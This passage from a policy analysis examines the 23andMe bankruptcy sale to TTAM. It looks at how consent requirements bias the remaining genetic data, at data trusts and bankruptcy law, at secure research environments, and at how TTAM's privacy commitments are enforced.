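The main objection is that the bill would push sales out of bankruptcy court. In *Written Testimony of Brook Gotberg* (2025), a statement for the same hearing, the law professor argues that a company short of cash would sell its data before filing. No judge or ombudsman would examine the deal, and the price would probably be lower. Customers could sue for breach of the privacy policy, but an insolvent company can't keep all its promises and tends to break those that cost least to break. Gotberg instead wants Congress to regulate sales of personal data both in and out of bankruptcy, with statutory penalties and a small set of standard privacy policies. The strictest policy would ban any sale of the data and require the company to destroy it when it closed.

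The 23andMe case supports part of this argument. The company's lawyers designed two structures to avoid state consent laws, so other lawyers would surely look for ways around a federal one. A seller that stayed out of bankruptcy would still face those state laws and the Federal Trade Commission if it sold the data, but not if its owners sold their shares instead. This strengthens the case for a rule covering every transfer and change of control. Public Citizen, which supports the bill, argues that consumers should reaffirm their consent whether the transfer happens in bankruptcy "or otherwise".

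Creditors would also lose money. If 23andMe's $305 million price had been scaled by the share of customers who agreed, it would have been about $129 million at Detroit's 42% and about $70 million at Geneva's 23%. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because the price also covered the brand and laboratories, and active customers who answer emails are worth more to a researcher. But a lower price would have reduced compensation for victims of the data breach, the same customers the consent rule was meant to protect.

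A slow consent process could also prevent a sale. The Detroit researchers spent about 13 months collecting answers, while 23andMe went from filing for bankruptcy to closing its sale in under four months. It was losing money every day. Bidders would have to name a price before they knew how many records they would get. A contract could set a price per consenting customer, which would address that uncertainty but not the delay.

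The ombudsman suggested that the buyer wait for consent before using each record. TTAM could then have asked people when they next logged in, with no court deadline. This is probably the best compromise for a company running out of money, but the bill doesn't allow it because it requires consent before the court approves the sale.

On a rough estimate, about 93% of 23andMe's customers would have had to agree for asking them to be cheaper than the company's reserve plan, so even ACT's 86% agreement rate would have been too low. Companies will therefore rarely ask for consent if the rules leave open a cheaper route without it.

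Some evidence suggests that people want more than notice. Cote and colleagues report that ACT's researchers surveyed some of the participants who had agreed to share their data. About 69% said it was very important that the researchers had asked, and 67% found it unacceptable just to notify people. Since these participants had agreed, their answers don't simply reflect opposition to sharing.

### Who stays in the data

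Asking for consent also changes who is in the data, because some groups answer more often than others. In Geneva, 40% of men aged 60 or over signed the form, compared with 16% of men aged 18 to 40. The rate was 32% for Swiss patients and 20% for foreign patients.

Take a company with a million customers. Suppose that 80% belong to a group that agrees at 40%, and the other 20% belong to a group that agrees at 20%:

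| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800,000 | 320,000 |
| Smaller group | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Smaller group's share | 20% | 11% |

More generally, if a group makes up a share s of the data and agrees at rate a, while everyone else agrees at rate b, its new share is:

s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

A model trained on the remaining records would usually be worse for both groups, especially the smaller one. Random error in an estimated genetic effect shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people. If the company estimated effects separately for each group, the error would grow by a factor of about 1.6 for the larger group (√2.5) and 2.2 for the smaller one (√5). In a single model for everyone, training would also give the smaller group's errors only 11% of the total weight, instead of 20%. It may also be easier to tell that the people who stay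 were in the training data, since Knolle and colleagues found that the most exposed patients often came from groups that were small in the data.

The company could count each record from the smaller group twice during training, which would restore its 20% share. The data from the 160,000 missing people would still be absent, and the correction would be fair only if those who agreed resembled those who didn't, which they often don't. In Geneva, 7.6% of the patients who signed had cancer, compared with 5.1% of signers and non-responders together. A model trained only on the signers would therefore learn from data with a cancer rate about one and a half times that of the combined group. The data would also include too few people with dementia, who signed less often than average.

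The Detroit studies show how this can happen even when few people refuse. Black participants made up 54% of the living people the researchers tried to reach, but only 40% of those who signed. The researchers found current contact details for 72% of white participants and 56% of Black participants. Of those they reached, 35% of Black participants and 14% of white participants neither signed nor refused. Some of the gap may come from differences between the three studies, one of which recruited only African Americans. Cote and colleagues found no significant difference by race in whether people agreed, but they compared only those who signed with those who refused.

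Letting people opt out changes the data much less. If 13% of the million customers left, as at 23andMe, and people in the smaller group were twice as likely to leave, that group's share would fall only from 20% to about 18%. For this reason, Bosmani and colleagues recommend testing opt-out systems with strict ethics oversight. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of research on health records, found an average consent rate of 84% when people had to opt in, and 97% in the one study that reported a rate for opting out. That gap is much smaller than Geneva's figures would suggest, so a well-run opt-in request can avoid much of the bias. An opt-out also counts silence as agreement, even from customers who never received the message. Even among the ACT participants who had agreed to share their data, 40% found an opt-out unacceptable.

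If Congress passed the bill, the company would also have to delete the records of everyone who hadn't agreed, so nobody could later check how the remaining data differed from the original. The seller could keep a basis for comparison by counting customers by age, sex, ancestry and major illness before it asked for consent, and giving the totals to the buyer. The totals would describe groups, not individuals, so the deletion clause should not apply to them.

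## Data trusts and other independent stewards

A data trust puts someone other than the company in charge of the data, so the company's bankruptcy or sale doesn't have to determine what happens to it. Repeated requests for consent, by contrast, leave the data with the company. The idea of a data trust draws on trust law, which English courts developed over centuries to let one person look after property for another.

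### How a trust works

Suppose a father gives a bank $100,000 to spend on his daughter's education. He is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the daughter is the beneficiary. The bank legally owns the money but owes the daughter a fiduciary duty, so it must act in her interest, avoid conflicts of interest and keep her money apart from its own. She can sue if the bank breaks these duties, and its creditors can't take her money if it goes bankrupt.

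A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as medical research, rather than named beneficiaries. In the United States, the state attorney general usually enforces the trust. If the purpose becomes impossible to carry out, a court can redirect the property to the nearest workable purpose, which would suit a biobank whose founding project has ended.

Many organizations that call themselves data trusts are ordinary companies or contracts, and the name gives people none of these protections.

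### Samples, rights and accounts

David Winickoff, a legal scholar, and Richard Winickoff, a physician, proposed charitable trusts for biobanks in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2003. A tissue donor would sign a form transferring her interest in the sample to the trust. The trustee would have to keep or use the sample for the public's benefit, and the donors as a group could have a say in how the trust ran. Companies could still do research on the samples but would not own them.

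In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, proposed a different design, which they called "bottom-up" data trusts. People would pool their legal rights over their data, such as the GDPR rights to see it, move it and have it deleted, and trustees would exercise those rights for them. People could choose among trusts with different priorities, such as medical research or strict privacy, and switch between them. A company might also respond more readily to a trustee who could withdraw 100,000 records at once than to a single customer.

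MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit, is a cooperative rather than a trust. People keep copies of their health data in accounts that only they can unlock, and they decide for each project whether to share the data. Any account holder can become a member with one vote. If MIDATA failed, Swiss bankruptcy law would help account holders recover their data. Since 2021, anyone who can prove a legal or contractual right to data held by a bankrupt company has been able to demand it back. American bankruptcy law has no equivalent rule.

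The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates two kinds of steward. Data intermediaries connect people who have data with people who want to use it, and may not use the data for their own purposes. If an intermediary becomes insolvent, it must ensure reasonable continuity of service and give people a way to retrieve the data it stores. Data altruism organizations collect data that people donate for purposes such as medical research. They must be nonprofit and independent of any commercial company.

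The insolvency rule for intermediaries is unusual because it requires a steward to plan for its own failure. The rule doesn't cover companies like 23andMe that collect data for their own use. Few organizations have registered as either kind of steward, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the scheme for intermediaries voluntary.

### What enters the bankruptcy estate

Section 541(d) of the US Bankruptcy Code covers property to which a bankrupt company has only the legal title. The title enters the estate, but the beneficiaries' interest does not. The Supreme Court confirmed in Begier v. IRS (1990) that property a company holds in trust for someone else is therefore not available to its creditors. Applied to genetic data, the rule would work like this:

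| Arrangement | What enters the estate when the company fails |
|---|---|
| The company owns the data, as 23andMe did | The data |
| The company holds the data as trustee | The bare legal title, and a court can appoint a new trustee |
| A separate trust holds the data and the company has a licensed copy | The license, and possibly a dispute over the copy |
| A separate trust holds the data and the company can only analyze it on the trust's computers | The license |

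The protection depends on clear wording. When the cryptocurrency lender Celsius failed, the judge ruled in 2023 that about $4.2 billion in its interest-bearing accounts belonged to the estate, because the terms of use had given the company title. Courts also tend to treat donated samples as gifts. In 2007 the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Walsh, ruled on prostate tissue held at Washington University in St. Louis. Thousands of patients wanted their samples moved to their surgeon's new university, but the court held that they had given the samples away and could not redirect them.

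23andMe told customers that they controlled their genetic data, but its terms did not make it their trustee. In its sale order, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that everything TTAM was buying belonged to the estate and that 23andMe had good title to it.

If a struggling company gave its database to a trust and filed for bankruptcy a year later, the estate could probably reverse the gift as a fraudulent transfer, even if nobody had meant to cheat creditors. The Bankruptcy Code lets the estate recover property that an insolvent company gave away for too little in the two years before filing. A company therefore has to set up the trust while it is financially healthy, when it has the least reason to plan for failure.

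Licensing data to a company can weaken the protection a trust provides. A clause ending the company's access on the day it filed for bankruptcy would probably be unenforceable, as a similar clause in a privacy policy would be, and the bankruptcy estate might try to transfer the license to whoever bought the business. Short licenses that expire on a fixed date would be safer for the trust.

If a trust lets a company train a model on its data and the license doesn't cover ownership of the model, the model most likely belongs to the company and becomes part of its estate in bankruptcy. It could then be sold to an insurer, even though the trust keeps the data. The license could prevent this by making the trust the owner of the model's weights or by requiring the company to destroy them when the license ends.

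### Whether data can be trust property

A legal trust must hold property, and lawyers disagree about whether data qualifies. English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that a firm managing a publisher's subscriber database could not keep it as security for unpaid fees, because nobody can physically possess an electronic database. Lawyers who advised the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, concluded in 2019 that a legal trust was the wrong structure for data trusts.

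Delacroix and Lawrence avoid this problem by putting people's rights over the data into the trust. However, data protection rights belong to individuals and may not be fully transferable. A person could probably appoint a trustee to use her right of deletion, but she could also take the right back at any time. This flexibility is good for her but makes the trust a less stable basis for long research projects.

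Britain passed a law in December 2025 confirming that courts can recognize new kinds of property. It mainly concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The Law Commission, which drafted it, thought plain information would usually not qualify, because one person's use of it doesn't stop others from using it.

American law is more favorable to data trusts. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court noted that a trade secret can be the property of a trust, so a genotype database that its holder keeps confidential could qualify. Saliva samples are physical objects, so trustees can hold them in either country. The legal doubt is greatest for the electronic files, which are the easiest part to copy and sell.

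### When the steward is a nonprofit company

Most data stewards are nonprofit companies, which own their assets in the ordinary way, so section 541(d) doesn't help if one goes bankrupt. Section 363(d)(1) does help, because it allows a bankrupt nonprofit to sell property only as the law outside bankruptcy allows a nonprofit to transfer it. Judge Walsh called this "the antithesis of preemption" and noted that it did not apply to 23andMe, a commercial company.

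TTAM is a California public benefit corporation, so state law requires it to use its assets for its charitable purpose and generally to notify the state attorney general before selling substantially all of them. These rules would probably still apply if TTAM went bankrupt. The Bankruptcy Code requires a nonprofit's property transfers under a Chapter 11 plan to follow state law, so TTAM could not use a plan to avoid that law as easily as 23andMe did. Creditors can't force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, but they can sue it and seize its assets under state law.

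This improves on 23andMe's position, but it has two weak points. NewCo, a Delaware limited liability company that TTAM owns, holds the data. If NewCo went bankrupt and TTAM did not, a court would have to decide whether a nonprofit's subsidiary counts as a nonprofit. The rules also concern transfers, and a nonprofit can give a drug company a long, exclusive license without selling the data.

### UK Biobank

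The Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical foundation, set up UK Biobank as a charitable company whose directors are also its charity trustees. Its founding ethics framework made the company the legal owner of the samples and database but promised that the company would not sell the samples.

If UK Biobank closed after paying its debts, charity law would direct its remaining assets to similar charitable purposes. If it became insolvent, its creditors could be paid from its general assets, because an English court held in 1981, in a case about a Liverpool heart hospital, that a charitable company does not hold those assets on trust in the strict sense. A liquidator would still face the GDPR's rules on health data, the terms of participants' consent and probably intense political pressure. But UK Biobank's status as a charitable company would not keep the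 database out of the liquidation unless it had put the database in a separate trust.

UK Biobank licenses its data to companies and universities on similar terms. Researchers may not try to identify participants or pass the data on, and they must return their results so that others can use them. If an AI company that used UK Biobank went bankrupt, its buyer would need UK Biobank's approval to continue the research. Any model the company had already taken away would be harder to control.

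### Secure research environments

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded their own copies of UK Biobank's data. In 2024 it moved research onto its own cloud platform, where people analyze the data without taking it away. Systems like this are called secure or trusted research environments, and they usually work as follows:

1. The steward approves the researcher and the project.
2. The researcher logs in to the steward's computers and runs the analysis there. The system blocks downloads of individual records.
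3. When the researcher wants to take out a result, such as a table or a trained model, staff or software check it for personal information.
4. The steward keeps a log of what each person did.

OpenSAFELY, which analyzes the records of most patients of family doctors in England, is stricter. Researchers write their code using made-up records, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the real ones. The real records stay with the companies that already store them, and the researchers never see an individual patient's record. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the code they ran.

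This design makes the failure of a company that uses the data much less serious. A bankrupt drug company would have a login instead of a copy of the database, and the steward could switch the login off if the license did not pass to the buyer. However, moving to a platform does not remove copies that are already outside it. UK Biobank records were on sale in China in April 2026, so someone had a copy outside the platform.

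Checking whether a model is safe to release is harder than checking a table. GRAIMATTER, a British project on this problem, found in 2022 that research environments had no mature way of doing it. Some models are unsafe by design. A nearest-neighbor model, for example, contains its training records because it makes predictions by comparing new patients with them. For a large neural network, the steward would have to run attacks like those Knolle and colleagues used, and measure the risk to the few highly exposed patients as well as the average risk. Alternatively, the steward could keep the model inside the research environment and let outsiders send it questions.

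Keeping the data in one place also makes the steward's own failure more serious. All of Us, a health study run by the US National Institutes of Health, lets researchers analyze individual records on its own platform. *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the study released data on 747,000 people, including 535,000 genomes, just as the government was cutting its funding. A public program is unlikely to sell its database to pay creditors, but it can lose the money for the staff and computers that keep the data safe and usable.

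### TTAM's promises

TTAM is the largest test so far of whether a nonprofit buyer can do a steward's job. Anne Wojcicki supplied all the money for the purchase, runs the organization and was one of three directors at the time of the sale. In October 2025 it announced two more directors, the biotechnology entrepreneur Brad Margus and the Stanford scientist Stephen Quake (23andMe Research Institute, 2025).

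Exhibit D of the purchase agreement lists TTAM's additional privacy commitments. 23andMe (2025) and several states published summaries:

| Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Customers can always delete their data and opt out of research | Models and studies that already used the data |
| In a later bankruptcy or change of control, genetic data goes only to a "qualified domestic entity" that adopts TTAM's privacy policies | Whether the new owner may later change those policies |
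| TTAM will not give insurers personal information without the customer's authorization | Models trained on that information |
| TTAM will not share data with people or companies tied to countries such as China | American companies |
| TTAM will obey privacy laws that exempt nonprofits | Laws that don't exist yet |
| TTAM will report on privacy each year to attorneys general who ask | Reports to customers |
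| TTAM will set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days | What powers the board has |

TTAM also promised two years of identity theft monitoring and continued access for academic researchers. None of the published summaries mentions trained models.

The promise to obey laws that exempt nonprofits is probably the most valuable, because without it TTAM could have avoided many state privacy laws. The promise about a later sale is similar to the Toysmart conditions, but it doesn't require the buyer to be in the same business. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Helps Secure North Carolinians' 23andMe Genetic Data* goes further, reporting that TTAM will not sell or transfer genetic data to any for-profit company. 23andMe's earlier list doesn't include this ban, so the states may have won it in the final negotiations.

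TTAM revised its commitments on June 19, 2025, during the sale hearing, but the revisions protect only residents of the 28 states and the District of Columbia that settled that day. California and Texas did not settle and continued to object. Alaska negotiated its own form of the consent rule that the judge declined to impose for everyone. Under that term, TTAM must not disclose the data of Alaskans who had not joined the research program unless it gets their informed consent within 12 months.

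23andMe (2025) also announced that TTAM would keep the existing privacy policies "in perpetuity". The court's order, however, lets TTAM use personal information for a new purpose after telling the affected customers, and requires their consent only where privacy law does. TTAM's annual reports must also summarize any material changes to its privacy statements, so the parties evidently expected some.

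### Who can enforce the promises

Customers can't enforce TTAM's agreement to buy 23andMe, because under section 12.12 it gives no rights to outsiders. The seller, 23andMe's old company, now exists mainly to pay creditors and has little reason to sue TTAM over privacy. Customers still have their rights under the privacy policy and state law, and the sale order protects those rights even though TTAM bought the business free and clear of other claims.

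The states are in a stronger position because Judge Walsh's order requires TTAM to comply with Exhibit D, so breaking a promise would also violate a court order. States keep their usual power to enforce their laws against the new owner. They can also ask for the annual reports, which cover data breaches, customers' problems with deletion, and the results of an outside security audit that tests whether TTAM deletes data. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Supports Proposed Sale of 23andMe* presents these deletion checks as one of the main gains from the settlement, though the states in the group still object to any auction of DNA.

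The reports are highly confidential, and TTAM only has to make reasonable efforts to prepare them. The first was due around April 2026. Customers can't read it and may never learn whether any state asked for it. The states' interest may also fade as the attorneys general who negotiated the deal leave office.

California's attorney general also supervises the state's charities and could act if TTAM misused charitable assets. But Californians did not get the revised terms, so they have fewer contractual protections than Pennsylvanians, even though their attorney general has the most authority over TTAM. Foreign regulators can act as well. Before the sale closed, Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner reminded TTAM that the province's privacy law would continue to cover data 23andMe had collected there.

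### The privacy advisory board

TTAM set up the board, but apparently late. The sale closed in mid-July 2025, so the 90 days ran out by mid-October, and the 23andMe Research Institute announced the board on October 30. Its three members are Peggy Bodin, chief privacy officer of the hospital company HCA Healthcare, and the law professors Fred Cate and Jonathan Zittrain.

They are well qualified in privacy law. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) had described a board that also had expertise in bioethics and cybersecurity, but the institute's announcement identifies no bioethicist. Cate also wrote the expert report that 23andMe filed in the sale case. That doesn't mean he will approve whatever TTAM does, but a customer who wanted an independent check might have preferred someone neither side had hired.

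The board's limited powers are a bigger problem. Judge Walsh's opinion described an independent board that would "ensure compliance" with privacy laws. The board TTAM announced advises on data protection, new regulations and the privacy effects of new technology. Nothing in the announcement lets it stop a project, inspect records or publish its findings.

Many public bodies have similar limits. The chief executive of All of Us chooses the members of its advisory panel, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *All of Us Research Program Advisory Panel*. But the panel's official recommendations go to a separate NIH council, so someone outside the program sees them.

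In 2016 the AI company DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, voluntarily appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals. The panel had its own budget and published critical reports, so it was stronger than TTAM's board appears to be. The company disbanded the panel when its health team moved to Google in 2018. To survive a change of control, a board needs a basis that the new owner can't remove, such as a statute, a trust deed or a court order.

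### The judge's three questions

Neil Richards, the privacy ombudsman, had asked the court to have TTAM promise never to use customers' data in ways inconsistent with their best interests, which would have been stronger than an advisory board. Judge Walsh thought this was essentially a fiduciary duty and would protect customers well, but he refused to impose it. He asked who would decide what the duty required, who could sue to enforce it, and which tribunal would settle disputes. He concluded that a bankruptcy judge could not build the system needed to answer these questions, and suggested that Richards take the idea to legislators.

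Trust law already establishes who interprets a trustee's duty and who enforces it. Trustees first decide for themselves what their duty requires, and can ask a court for directions if they are unsure. Beneficiaries can sue to enforce a private trust, and the attorney general can sue to enforce a charitable one. State courts have heard such disputes for generations. TTAM could therefore have adopted the duty voluntarily by declaring itself trustee of the database, without the judge having to invent anything.

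Defining the duty is harder because customers have different interests. A study that helps people with Parkinson's disease may give a healthy customer no benefit and slightly increase her privacy risk. If "best interests" meant each customer's own interests, the duty might block much of the research that customers had signed up for. A duty to the research purpose, as in a charitable trust, would avoid this but protect individuals less. A workable duty might allow research within each person's consent but ban uses that work against customers, such as helping insurers charge them more.

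Deciding who can sue the steward involves a similar trade-off. If all 13 million customers could sue for damages, a single mistake could bankrupt the steward and put the database up for sale again, but if only the attorney general could sue, enforcement would depend on one official's priorities. Legislators could let customers seek court orders to stop harmful uses and leave financial penalties to the state. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018 and Congress has not passed, would have given online companies a duty of loyalty to their users, enforced by the FTC and the states.

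Lina Khan and David Pozen, two legal scholars, argued in 2019 that fiduciary duties to customers conflict with the duties directors already owe to the company and its shareholders. This objection is strong for a commercial DNA company but weaker for TTAM, a nonprofit with no shareholders. But a nonprofit running out of money must also consider its creditors, and that is when a fiduciary duty to customers would be tested most severely.

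### Money, accountability and evidence

Evidence that data trusts work is thin. The Open Data Institute ran three short British pilots in 2019, on wildlife crime, food waste and city data. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an "urban data trust" for sensor data from a new district of Toronto, then abandoned the project in 2020. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped found, funded three more pilots in 2021. One explored a trust for patients in England, after more than a million people had opted out of a plan to collect records from family doctors. These pilots mostly produced designs and lessons rather than a permanent trust with many members.

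The legal argument that section 541(d) protects a genetic database is good, but no court appears to have decided the question, so the first trust to rely on that argument will be the test case.

Trustees can also be unaccountable. A person can leave a company by closing her account, but a charitable trust with a public purpose may owe her nothing individually. The Winickoffs' model gives donors a collective voice, and MIDATA gives members a vote. Both depend on people taking part, but most users of the Australian consent platform CTRL logged in only once. If few members take part, an independent trustee may end up representing only those few.

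Funding is the hardest practical problem. Stewards need money for storage, security and staff whether or not anyone is paying for research. If this cost only $1 a year for each of 23andMe's 13 million customers, an endowment earning 4% would have to be about $325 million to cover it, more than TTAM paid for the business. LunaDNA, which gave people shares in return for their genetic data, has already closed.

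Stewards without an endowment need customers, donors or licensees, all of whom have some influence over them. The drug companies that paid for some of UK Biobank's gene sequencing got the results months before other researchers. TTAM still sells tests, and the 23andMe Research Institute (2026) hired its first head of philanthropy in June to raise donations. Its founder wants almost eight times as many users. A nonprofit that needs to grow this much has some of the same reasons as a commercial company to use its data more widely.

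A company that puts its database in trust will find it harder to borrow, because lenders won't accept data as security if the borrower can't sell it. The company may therefore fail sooner, and its creditors will then get less. At 23andMe, a trust would have protected the DNA of the data breach victims but probably left them with much less compensation, unless the company had carried enough insurance.
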